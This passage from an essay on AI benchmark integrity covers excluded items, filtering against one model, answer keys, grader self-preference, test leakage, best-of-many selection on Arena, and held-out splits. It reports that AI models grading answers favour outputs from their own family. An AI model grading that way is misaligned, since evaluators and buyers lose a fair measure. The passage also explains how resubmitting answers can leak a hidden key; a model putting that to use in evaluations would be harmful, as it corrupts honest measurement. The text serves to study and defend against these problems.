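GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified is a prominent example of a result that leaves out some test items. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported a score of 74.9%, up from 69.1% for its predecessor, o3. OpenAI explained in a note that it had omitted 23 of the 500 tasks because they "could not run on our infrastructure". *Introducing GPT‑5*, OpenAI's announcement for the general public, also said that all runs used a fixed set of 477 tasks.

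A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means that GPT-5 solved about 357 of them. The result for all 500 depends on what one assumes about the other 23:

| Assumption about the 23 missing tasks | Solved out of 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 would fail all of them | 357 | 71.4% |
| GPT-5 would do as well as on the rest | about 374 | 74.9% |
| GPT-5 would solve all of them | 380 | 76.0% |

The 71.4% is a lower limit, not a corrected score, because it's unfair to count a task as the model's failure if the task can't run on a company's computers. The comparison with o3 is sound in this respect, since both models took the same 477 tasks. The uncertainty matters when comparing GPT-5 with another company's model that took all 500. A model that scored 73% on the full set would look worse than GPT-5, though it might be better.

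Evaluators commonly left tasks out, typically because a task's checks needed internet access or because it required incompatible versions of two programs. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Anthropic used 489 of the 500 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then later fixed the problems and used all 500. Epoch AI, which has no model of its own in the ranking, leaves out 16.

Epoch AI also estimated how much its own omissions affect scores. On the public ranking run by the benchmark's developers, GPT-5 mini scored 59.9% on all tasks and would have scored 59.8% without the 16 tasks Epoch AI omits. In the worst case, the difference could reach 3.2 points, but Epoch AI expects it to be far smaller because models had already solved 11 of the 16 tasks in at least one run. OpenAI's 23 tasks are a different set, so their effect may not have been equally small, but Epoch AI's estimate makes the 71.4%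 look unlikely.

Evaluators can guard against bias here by publishing which items they exclude and why. A good exclusion rule refers only to the item, such as "drop a task if the known correct fix fails on our machines", and the evaluator applies it before looking at any model's results. OpenAI named the 23 tasks it excluded, so anyone can look up how other models did on them. Seven of the tasks concern the plotting library matplotlib. Where a few points could decide a purchase, the evaluator should also report the score with the excluded items counted as failures.

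### Filtering against a model

As models improve, old tests become too easy to tell them apart. Evaluators often respond by filtering: they run a model on many candidate items and keep only those it fails. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, describes filtering with a panel of models. Contributors were to submit an exact-answer question only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The panel for text questions consisted of four models from OpenAI, one from Google and one from Anthropic.

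Filtering out the questions that one model answers correctly lowers that model's score relative to others. Suppose models A and B each get 600 of 1,000 candidate questions right. The evaluator keeps the 400 that A gets wrong, so A scores 0% on the new test. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B gets about 240 of the 400 right and scores 60%. If B makes exactly the same mistakes as A, it also scores 0%. Real models fall somewhere in between, and related models tend to share more mistakes.

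A funder could exploit this by filtering against a competitor's model. It could also gain the same advantage unintentionally, because a developer that wants a very hard test will naturally filter against the best model on the market, which may belong to its main rival. If it filters against its own model instead, it puts itself at a disadvantage.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how filtering questions against one model changes the scores of others. They used 18 language models and four sets of questions about language and common sense. They filtered each set against each model in turn, then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions. Filtering with a stronger model generally made the questions harder for the other models too. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before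 filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter model. Models did much worse when the filter was built on the same underlying model as they were. Some of the changes in ranking were noise, because when all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few items can change their order.

These models were much weaker than today's, but Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, found a related problem using 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. When Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the four options, without the question, it picked the right one 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Wrong options often contain phrases that no real law would use.

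Ovcharov removed the items that Haiku got right in at least five of eight attempts with the options in random order. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku's accuracy fell to 20.4%, which is worse than guessing. But GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still answered 51.5% of them correctly without seeing the question. The filtering had removed a shortcut for Haiku that GPT-5.6 could still use, so comparing the two on the filtered test would favour GPT-5.6.

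#### What filtering leaves behind

Filtering also changes what a test measures. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that filtering can remove from a test whole skills that the task requires but the filter model has already mastered. If an evaluator filters 500 clear and 500 difficult X-rays against the pneumonia model, 25 clear and 150 difficult ones remain. Clear cases make up half of the hospital's work but only 14% of the filtered test.

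The filter also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. When the key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure, so the filter keeps the question. If 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key and the model solves 90% of the others, the filter keeps 98 sound questions and probably all 20 bad ones. The share of wrong keys then rises from 2% to about 17%.

The real figure for part of Humanity's Last Exam is close to this. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. The reviewers had selected questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the rate may differ in the rest of the benchmark. Phang and colleagues also found that filtered sets contained an unusually large share of items on which human annotators disagreed.

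An evaluator who needs a harder test can reduce these problems by filtering against models from several developers, and by marking those models in the ranking or leaving them out of it. Alternatively, human experts can rate the difficulty of the items, as OpenAI's reviewers did for SWE-bench Verified. In either case, the evaluator should check the answer key again after filtering and also test every model on an unfiltered random sample, because only that sample can show how the models do on ordinary work.

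### The answer key

A funder with influence over the answer key can change a score without changing any of the questions. Among the 200 X-rays, 20 may show a faint shadow that competent radiologists interpret differently. The company offers to have the radiologists who labelled its training data write the answer key. The model has learned their habits, so it agrees with them on 16 of the 20 doubtful images, but with an outside panel on only 10. It scores 165 out of 200 (82.5%) with the outside panel's key and 171 (85.5%) with the company's. If later laboratory tests support the outside panel, the company's key inflated the score by three percentage points, even though the company's radiologists gave their honest opinion.

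When answers are essays, conversations or translations, there is often no fixed key, so a grader, now often another AI model, judges each answer. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 for developers shows how much discretion this leaves. OpenAI reported a score of 69.6% on MultiChallenge, a test by Scale AI of how well models use information from earlier in a conversation. The test's usual grader is GPT-4o, but OpenAI found that it often scored answers wrongly and replaced it with o3-mini, another OpenAI model, which did better on the samples OpenAI inspected.

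The change may well have made the scores more accurate, and OpenAI disclosed it. But the announcement included no scores from the usual grader, so readers could compare OpenAI's models with each other but not with other developers' results under the original rules.

#### Suppliers that also grade

In the simulation by Bansal and Maini described earlier, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each supplied the training data for one copy of a model and then graded both copies. The recorded preferences add up to 803 for each grader:

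| Grader | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers | Elo ratings of the two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) | 1003 and 996 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) | 959 and 1040 |

The gap under Claude is large by the industry's standards. Bansal and Maini note that people publicly celebrate leads of only 5 to 20 points on the best-known public ranking.

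The calculated "self-bias" was 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from the same 93-vote difference. GPT-4o gave its own copy 93 more votes than Claude did, so Claude necessarily gave its own copy 93 more than GPT-4o did. The percentages differ only because the formula divides 93 by different totals. Without a neutral judge, it is impossible to tell from these votes which of the two graders was biased.

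The simulation also can't show how strong the effect would be with human graders. A real supplier employs many people, whose tastes partly cancel out, although shared instructions and training may make those tastes more alike. Both simulated companies acted in good faith, so the experiment didn't test whether a company might deliberately favour a large customer to keep its business.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3) as both suppliers and graders. For each pair of suppliers, they calculated how far each grader's win rate for its own copy exceeded the average of the two graders' rates. With Mistral as the model in training, the excess averaged 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but it was practically zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with a second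 trained model. So the effect can be large, but its size depends on which suppliers are compared.

The graders' bias did not seem to come from recognising the answers of models trained on their data. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify those answers, they did about as well as guessing. Much of the effect came from style. After another model rewrote the answers to remove their characteristic style, the excess for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Telling the graders to avoid the bias didn't help. The effect was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

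#### An independent key

The best protection is therefore an answer key that nobody involved in the training has produced. Such a key is fairly easy to make when a computer can work out the answers. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell if a given version of a program meets another program's requirements. Chen and Liu computed every answer with two programs by different authors and kept an item only if the two agreed. AI models proposed many of the items, but Chen and Liu discarded the answers the models suggested.

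No such program exists for X-rays. The evaluator can use laboratory results where they exist and otherwise ask two panels of radiologists to judge the images separately. None of the radiologists should have labelled the training data or know what the model answered. Images on which the panels disagree are probably among the difficult ones, so the evaluator shouldn't just drop them from the test. It can report the score with and without them.

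If AI models have to do the grading, using several is safer than using one. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, had 11 models answer questions about pictures and grade all the answers, including their own. Even after adjustment for each model's ability and each grader's leniency, every model favoured its own answers, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 points for the smallest model. A majority vote of all 11 matched human judgement in 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single grader.

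However, a majority is less independent than it looks if the graders are related, and at least four of the 11 were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, graders from the same series as the supplier also favoured its copy, by 8.9% on average.

### Who wrote the items

Evaluators increasingly let AI models write test items, because human experts are slow and expensive. A developer can then influence a test simply because the evaluator uses its model. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, all three translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote them graded the translations. Each model ranked itself first on average across four languages.

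Xu and colleagues separated the effect of writing the items from the effect of grading. In a ranking with three places, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts when an independent program did the grading. When the model also did the grading, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

This probably happens because each model repeats a few familiar patterns when it writes in a language it handles poorly, and those patterns are then easier for it to translate. The effect may be much weaker in English, where models write more varied texts. *Silencer* (2025) found the same general tendency on two other tasks.

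Two checks from 2026 found little favouritism on average. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, tested 24 models on 750 tasks that require the use of online tools. Models from several families had written the tasks. For the 17 models whose own family had written some of them, the average advantage on those tasks was only 0.5 points. But the average hid very large differences:

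| Model | Tasks by its own family | Other tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.2% | 24.0% | +28.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.9% | 46.4% | +25.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 41.8% | −18.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 24.0% | 43.0% | −19.0 |

The published averages imply that the two negative results rest on about 25 to 30 tasks each, so luck could explain part of them. GLM-5.1's result rests on about 115 tasks, or 15% of the test, and is much harder to attribute to luck. Excluding the tasks by its own family lowered the model's overall score from 50.3% to 46.4% and moved it from second place to third. The inflation of 3.9 points is again the share times the difference (0.15 × 25.5). The rest of the ranking hardly changed.

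In the other check, Chen and Liu took 60 of their 240 items from the software's official test suites and 60 each from Claude, GPT and Gemini models. No model did significantly better on its own family's items. The largest advantage was 10 points, for GPT-4.1, which could be due to chance with so few items. The only significant difference was that Gemini did worse on its own items, scoring 70.0%, than on those by the other models, where it scored 83.9%.

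A difference of this kind may arise because one family writes easier or harder items than another, so it doesn't prove favouritism. If Gemini wrote the hardest items, for example, its own score on them would suffer, and the GPT models would look better on their own items by comparison. Testing unrelated models on the same items helps to separate the two explanations. If unrelated models also do better on GLM's tasks, the tasks are easy, but if only GLM's models do, the tasks favour them. A buyer choosing between models needs to worry mainly about favouritism. Easy items inflate every model's score, so they matter to a buyer who wants to know how many mistakes to expect.

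Evaluators should record whether each test item came from an AI model, a funder or another source, and publish separate scores for each source. Small groups of items make it hard to tell bias from chance. If a funder supplies 50 of a test's 200 X-rays, luck alone can easily produce a 12-point gap between the score on those X-rays and the score on the rest. A real gap of that size in the funder's favor would inflate the overall score by three points, and evaluators might still mistake it for chance.

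## How seeing the test and choosing what to publish change a score

A test with a fair mix of cases and a sound answer key can still give an inflated score. The developer's staff may have seen some items in advance, or tested many versions of the model and published only the best result. Inspecting the test won't reveal either problem.

### Leaked items

When a model has met part of a test in training, its score is again a weighted average:

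score = leaked share × accuracy on leaked items + (1 − leaked share) × true accuracy

Suppose that 20% of the items in the X-ray test ended up in the training data, and that the pneumonia model gets all of those right. On the rest it does as well as it would in a hospital:

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 82.5% = 86%

The leak inflates the score by 3.5 points, which is the share of items leaked (0.2) times the gain from memory on those items (17.5 points). A weaker model gains more from the same leak because it would otherwise have got more of the leaked items wrong. With a true accuracy of 60%, it would gain 8 points. The inflation also depends on which items leak. The pneumonia model scores 88.5% if the leaked X-rays are all difficult and 83.5% if they are all clear. These figures are upper limits because they assume the model remembers every leaked answer.

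A leak's effect on a comparison depends on which models trained on the leaked items. The rival model from the previous section is the better of the two, with a true accuracy of 85%. If only the company's model trained on the leaked items, it scores 86% and comes first. If both models trained on them and remember them all, the rival scores 88% and stays ahead, although both scores are too high. A leak to one funder is therefore more likely to mislead a buyer choosing between models than a leak to both companies. Funders can get such access by contract, as OpenAI did with problems from FrontierMath.

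#### A public test that leaked to everyone

The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are public, and they leaked to OpenAI's rivals as well as to OpenAI, which created the test. In the probing described earlier, GPT-5 questioned the other model. It had each task's description, original fix and hidden checks, and it changed its approach based on the other model's answers. GPT-5 could have given the answer away, so a second model checked the strongest cases for this, and staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

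When GPT-5 quoted a few words of one description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled, word for word, a comment that a programmer had written in the code. OpenAI acknowledges that the three models probably differ in ability, so the probing can't show which developer's model had memorised the most.

OpenAI found a clue to the effect on scores in faulty tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In many, as in the "edit_only" task, the hidden checks required a detail, such as a function name, that the description never mentioned.

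GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it solved them all in a single run, and did so from memory, they added 6.2 points to its score. The real effect of memory could be smaller, because a model can sometimes guess a function name, or larger, because memory may also have helped with valid tasks.

The same probing found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommended instead, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, so a test that leaks less can still be a poor measure.

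### Using the test without training on it

A test can influence a model even if the developer keeps every test item out of the training data. Engineers may choose between versions by their test scores, adjust the model's instructions until the score rises, or collect training data that resembles the test.

Suppose the X-ray company's engineers notice that all the test images come from one hospital, so they train the model on several thousand other X-rays from that hospital. Accuracy on that hospital's images rises to 88% but stays at 82.5% elsewhere. The test score now overstates the model's accuracy for buyers elsewhere by 5.5 points, yet a search of the training data for test images would find none. If the test had been a fair sample of the buyers' X-rays, the same approach would have made the model better at its job. The harm therefore depends on how much the test differs from the work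 the model is meant to do.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues measured how much such training can help. They studied the vote-based ranking run by LMArena, now called Arena. They trained three copies of a small language model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena's comparisons. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 demanding questions from Arena's users. The copies also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

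| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points, a relative gain of 112%, but general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, didn't improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena's kind of question. However, MMLU doesn't measure how helpful a model is in conversation, so the Arena data may also have made the model more useful to people who ask similar questions.

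Arena replied that ArenaHard has fixed questions and an AI judge, whereas the real ranking uses new questions and human votes. This is a fair objection to treating 112% as a gain on the real ranking. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between the two, but that correlation describes how the two rank models in general, and a model trained specifically for one might not gain as much on the other.

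A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every question that Arena's users ask that model. Singh and colleagues used each developer's share of the comparisons to estimate that Google had received 19.2% of the data, OpenAI 20.4%, and all 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, a combined 29.7%.

Arena replied that open models' share was 40.9%, not 8.8%. Most of the gap comes from different definitions. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, while the paper's two categories of open model add up to 38.6%.

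The data help with future tests partly because users repeat questions. Of the questions that Singh and colleagues collected in December 2024, 7.3% were asked again word for word in January 2025. A developer can also study what users ask about and adjust its mix of training data, or have a model write similar questions. Singh and colleagues think developers are probably using the data in ways like these, but their experiment shows only what a developer could gain by doing so.

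### The best of many versions

Suppose now that the X-ray company trains ten versions of its model, all with a true accuracy of 82.5%. The evaluator scores each version on its own random sample of 400 X-rays. Luck alone scatters the scores around 82.5%, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance) of 1.9 points:

√(0.825 × 0.175 ÷ 400) = 0.019

On average, the highest of ten such scores lies 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. If the company publishes only the best result, its expected score is therefore:

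82.5% + 1.54 × 1.9 points = 85.4%

The inflation is about 2.9 points, although the evaluator measured every version correctly. It grows with the number of versions, quickly at first and then slowly, and it halves when each sample is four times as large:

| Versions tested | Expected inflation with 400 items each | Expected inflation with 1,600 items each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
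| 3 | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 2.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 27 | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 4.3 points | 2.1 points |

The inflation is usually smaller if all ten versions take the same 400 items. An easy sample then helps every version equally, so the company can pick a winner only from the differences between versions. If *r* is the correlation between two versions' results on the same items, the inflation is:

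1.54 × 1.9 points × √(1 − *r*)

With a correlation of 0.75, this comes to about 1.5 points. If all ten versions give identical answers, they get the same score, so picking among them doesn't change it.

But reusing items makes the remaining luck harder to detect. Retesting the winning version on the same items will give much the same score, whereas on a new sample its expected score would return to 82.5%. The developer can also study which items each version missed and prepare the next version for them.

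Versions of a real model usually differ in quality, so choosing the best is a sensible way to build a product. If true accuracy also varied between versions with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the highest scorer of ten, each tested on a separate sample, would be expected to score 4.1 points above the average version. About half of that lead would be real superiority, and the other half would be luck, which inflates the score. A reader can't separate the two from a single published score.

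#### Private tests on Arena

Singh and colleagues found this kind of selection on Arena. They combined records of two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025 to find unreleased models. Some developers were testing several anonymous versions at once and didn't have to publish the scores. Meta had 27 such versions in the month before it released Llama 4, Google had 10 over three months, and academic labs had none.

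The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. They tried private testing themselves with models from Cohere, an AI developer. Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies' ratings had overlapping ranges of uncertainty, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes the best of several scores benefits from such noise. One pair of copies gives little information about the average gain.

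The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of versions and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing ten of them, but elsewhere in the paper they reported about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that the result depends on how much variation the researchers chose to include in the simulation. In its own analysis, Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

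A rough calculation gives a similar figure for equally good versions. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, luck typically moves a rating by about six points, so the highest-rated of 50 versions would be about 14 points too high. The simulated versions also differed in real ability, so some of their larger gain came from finding a better model. Arena says that helping developers find their best model is good. Even so, 11 points can matter on this ranking, because Bansal and Maini noted that people celebrate leads of 5 to 20 points.

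Arena also argues that the bias fades as new votes come in. Bias from luck does fade, but gradually. If the old votes stay in the average, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 lucky ones only reduces an 11-point bias to 6.6 points. By then the developer may already have had press coverage for its launch score. New votes also don't remove the advantage a developer gains by adapting a model to voters' tastes, because the new voters have similar tastes.

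With Llama 4, Meta went further and entered a version in the ranking that differed from the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the ranking's operator as saying that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator then added the downloadable version.

Both sides in the dispute have a stake in it. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and they disclosed this. Arena says that any developer could test as many versions as it had capacity for, under a policy public since March 2024, and that Arena tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. The researchers suspect that only some developers knew of the option, based largely on which ones used it.

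#### What the operator changed

In May 2025, LMArena (2025) introduced a "provisional" label for models whose developers had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had 2,000 new votes. The company also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the ranking. That September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), it began to mark scores as "preliminary" for every model that had been tested anonymously before release, regardless of how many versions had been tested.

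A later rule addresses the problem with Llama 4. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score at launch for a model not yet generally available must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the released version differs from the one tested.

Developers may still test several versions privately, with no fixed limit. Arena gives them the results and conversation data, and they can withdraw a version early, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Nobody can stop a public model's test once it has begun. Readers now get a warning that a score may be too high, but they don't learn how many versions the developer tried or how the others scored.

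Arena also earns money from the companies it ranks. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers for Arena's evaluations. Arena's annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

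This is a conflict of interest in the sense used earlier, because Arena decides how much private testing and data its own customers get. Customers pay for what they use, so they can quickly cut their spending if they are unhappy. None of this shows that Arena has favoured a customer. This income can't have prompted the practices that Singh and colleagues criticised, because the paid service started in September 2025, several months after their paper.

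### Safeguards

#### Access logs and protected files

An evaluator should log everyone who opens the test items, with the date and the reason. If the developer's engineers first saw a test X-ray after a version of the model had been trained, they can't have put it in that version's training data. The log should include test runs on the developer's own servers, since these also expose the items. But the log records only who had access, so it won't show whether an engineer who remembers that the test contains many scarred lungs collects training data to match.

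Nobody can record who accesses public test items. OpenAI recommends putting test items behind a password and adding "canary strings", unique pieces of text that developers can search for to remove the files from their training data. Both measures depend on developers' cooperation. OpenAI also recommends having experts write tests privately, which costs more.

#### Limits on test runs

Singh and colleagues suggest limiting a developer to three versions in testing at a time. In the X-ray example, testing three versions instead of 27 reduces the expected inflation from 3.8 points to 1.6. But a developer could still test 30 versions in ten rounds, so it is better to limit the total number tested for each release. The evaluator can also report only the overall score from trial runs, so that the developer doesn't learn which items its model got wrong.

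#### Registering runs in advance

Before each run, the developer should register the model's version, its settings, and whether the result is a trial or will count. A hospital that sees a score of 85.4% needs to know that the developer tested ten versions to work out that up to about 2.9 points may be luck.

Registering test runs works only if the evaluator holds the test items. If the company has its own copy, it can try 50 versions of its model in private and register only the last run, which then looks like a first attempt.

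#### Publishing every result

Singh and colleagues want the operator to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, with no option to retract. They accept that developers have good reasons to test unreleased models, such as getting early feedback. A developer may still avoid testing an experimental version if a poor score would stay on the developer's public record. The operator could reduce this risk by publishing such scores under code names when the finished model comes out.

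If the X-ray company had to publish all ten scores, readers would see them spread around 82.5%, with the advertised 85.4% at the top. The average would be a fair estimate if the versions were equally good, but it would underrate a winner that really was better than the others. To avoid this, the company can choose its best version, have the evaluator test it once on new items, and publish that score instead. A version that won only by luck would then score 82.5% on average, and a better one would still show its real advantage.

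#### Replacing used items

New items also deal with leaks if they replace the leaked items. If 20% of the X-rays have leaked and the evaluator replaces a random quarter of the test, about 15% of the test is still leaked items, and the inflation falls only from 3.5 to 2.6 points. With a good access log, the evaluator can replace exactly the items the company has seen. The evaluator should also check that the new items aren't near-copies of old ones, given how often Arena's users repeated a question.

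The replacements may be easier or harder than the originals, which would make old and new scores hard to compare. To check, the evaluator can run a few older models on both sets. Their training should have ended before anyone outside had access to either set, because a model trained on the old items would make the new ones look harder than they are.

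## Holding back part of the test and reading the gap

When a funder has seen some of a test's items, an evaluator can estimate how much this helped the model. It compares the model's score on those items with its score on similar items that the funder hasn't seen:

gap = score on the shared part − score on the held-out part

Suppose the pneumonia model scores 87.5% on X-rays that the company has had for months and 82.5% on X-rays it has never had. A hospital should rely on the held-out score, 82.5%, and use the five-point gap to judge how far to distrust any figure the company has already advertised from the shared X-rays.

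### Dividing the test

The comparison works only if the two parts are alike in everything except who has seen them. The evaluator can achieve this in five steps:

1. Build one pool of items according to the published test specification, and complete the answer key for the whole pool. In the X-ray example, the pool might be 1,600 images, half of them clear and half difficult.
2. Ask experts to sort the items by difficulty without looking at any model's answers. Then have a computer divide each level at random, so that each part gets 400 clear and 400 difficult X-rays.
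3. Give the funder at most one part, and record the date.
4. Leave the other part with a custodian who doesn't sell models or depend on the funder for money, such as a university or a public agency.
5. Run the finished model on both parts with the same settings, and publish both scores.

The answer key is written before the test is divided. If different panels wrote the keys for the two parts, a stricter panel for the held-out part would produce a gap by itself.

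Related items also have to stay together. Chalkidou and colleagues point out that people return for screening year after year, so a person's old images may be in the training data while their new ones are in the test. The computer should therefore assign all of a patient's images to the same part.

The company must also be able to trust the custodian. ITU's *Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (2023), a report for a joint group of two UN agencies, warns that someone who supplies test data and can access the submitted models could alter the data to make the test harder for competitors. The custodian can rule out later changes by publishing a digital fingerprint of the held-out file on the day the data is divided. This short code is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters a single pixel, but nobody can reconstruct the images from it.

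### Withholding the answers or the questions too

A custodian can withhold only the answers to the held-out items, or the questions as well. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, mentions both as ways to reduce contamination. The two differ greatly in what they still let a funder do.

A company that has the 800 held-out X-rays without the diagnoses can pay radiologists to diagnose them and train its model on the results. ITU therefore wants the images themselves kept secret. It adds that even unlabelled images help a developer, because they show what the test data look like as a whole. The company might learn, for instance, that a third of the images come from one make of scanner.

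Withholding only the answers works best when they are hard to work out. Epoch AI did this for some of the FrontierMath problems, which take expert mathematicians a long time to solve. Withholding answers gives little protection to X-rays that a radiologist can read in minutes, and the protection weakens as models become able to work out the answers themselves.

A funder that has the questions can also work out the answers from its scores. Suppose the company submits 800 diagnoses and gets back an exact score. If it changes one and resubmits, the score rises or falls by 0.125 points, which reveals the correct answer for that X-ray. The custodian can prevent this by rounding the score to a whole number and accepting only a few submissions.

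Withholding the questions as well stops the company from labelling or studying the held-out images. It can still read the specification and examine the shared part, which closely resembles the held-out part because a computer divided the two at random. If it can submit many versions of its model, it can also keep whichever changes raise the held-out score. For this reason, ITU recommends that a testing platform limit submissions.

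The questions stay secret only if the model runs on a computer its developer doesn't control. ITU concludes that a test run on the developer's own servers needs new data every time. All competing models should also be tested at the same time, or a developer could collect the questions with one model and use them to prepare another.

### How many items each part needs

The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of items needed in each part:

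n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

- *n* is the number of items in each part.
- *p₁* is the model's expected accuracy on the held-out part, here 0.825.
- *p₂* is its accuracy on the shared part if seeing the items helped by the amount the evaluator wants to detect, here 0.875.
- *z₁* limits false alarms. A value of 1.96 means that if there is no real difference, luck will produce an apparent one in only 5% of tests.
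- *z₂* sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference that is real. A value of 0.84 gives 80% power.

The terms p(1 − p) measure how much luck scatters each score. With these values, the formula gives:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.144 + 0.109] ÷ 0.05² ≈ 800

So the evaluator needs about 800 items in each part, or 1,600 in all. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps are very expensive to detect:

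| Rise to detect | Gap | Items needed in each part |
|---|---|---|
| 82.5% to 85% | 2.5 points | 3,400 |
| 82.5% to 87.5% | 5 points | 800 |
| 82.5% to 90% | 7.5 points | 330 |
| 82.5% to 92.5% | 10 points | 170 |

A model that had memorised every shared answer would score 100% on that part, and a few dozen items in each part would probably be enough to detect it. The large numbers of items are needed to detect milder effects, such as when a model remembers some of the items or engineers have tuned it to them.

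If the original 200 X-rays were split into two parts of 100, the test would detect a five-point gap only about one time in six, and the margin of error on the gap would be about ten points either way. A company could truthfully announce that the test found no significant gap, even though the test had little chance of finding one.

Evaluators seldom estimate the sample size they need. Chalkidou and colleagues cite earlier reviews of AI in medical imaging in which only two of 171 papers did so.

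An evaluator who mainly wants an accurate score can instead choose the size of the held-out set by the margin of error. With 800 held-out X-rays, a score of 82.5% has a margin of about 2.6 points either way. If the score for a particular group of patients matters, the held-out set needs enough cases from that group.

*Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan for a test of eye-screening software. The researchers wanted about equally precise results for each of the three main ethnic groups on the rarest and most serious form of diabetic eye disease. If software finds 90% of such cases, a test with 100 of them gives a confidence interval of 82.4% to 95.1%, and a test with 600 gives one of 87.3% to 92.3%. The researchers expected only 100 to 150 such cases among Black patients in 100,000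 screening visits, so they doubled the target to 200,000 visits.

#### When items are too expensive

Few evaluators can afford 1,600 research-level mathematics problems, or 1,600 X-rays that each need a panel of radiologists. Several methods work with fewer test items.

The held-out part can be smaller if the shared part is large. With 2,000 shared items, about 550 held-out items are enough to detect the five-point gap. But however large the shared part is, you still need at least about 450 held-out items, because the held-out score varies by chance.

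The evaluator can also commit in advance to testing only for a higher score on the shared part, since a lower one wouldn't suggest that the funder gained from seeing it. The first *z* then drops from 1.96 to 1.645, and 630 items in each part are enough. Analysing clear and difficult cases separately and then combining the results reduces the number of items needed by roughly another tenth, because it removes the effect of chance differences in the mix of cases between the two parts.

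If none of this is practical, the evaluator should give the funder only a handful of examples and hold back the rest. The evaluator then can't measure a gap, but it has less need to, because the advertised score comes from items the funder never saw. Sharing a large part of the test makes sense mainly when the funder already has the items, for example because it owns them.

### Correcting the gap for difficulty

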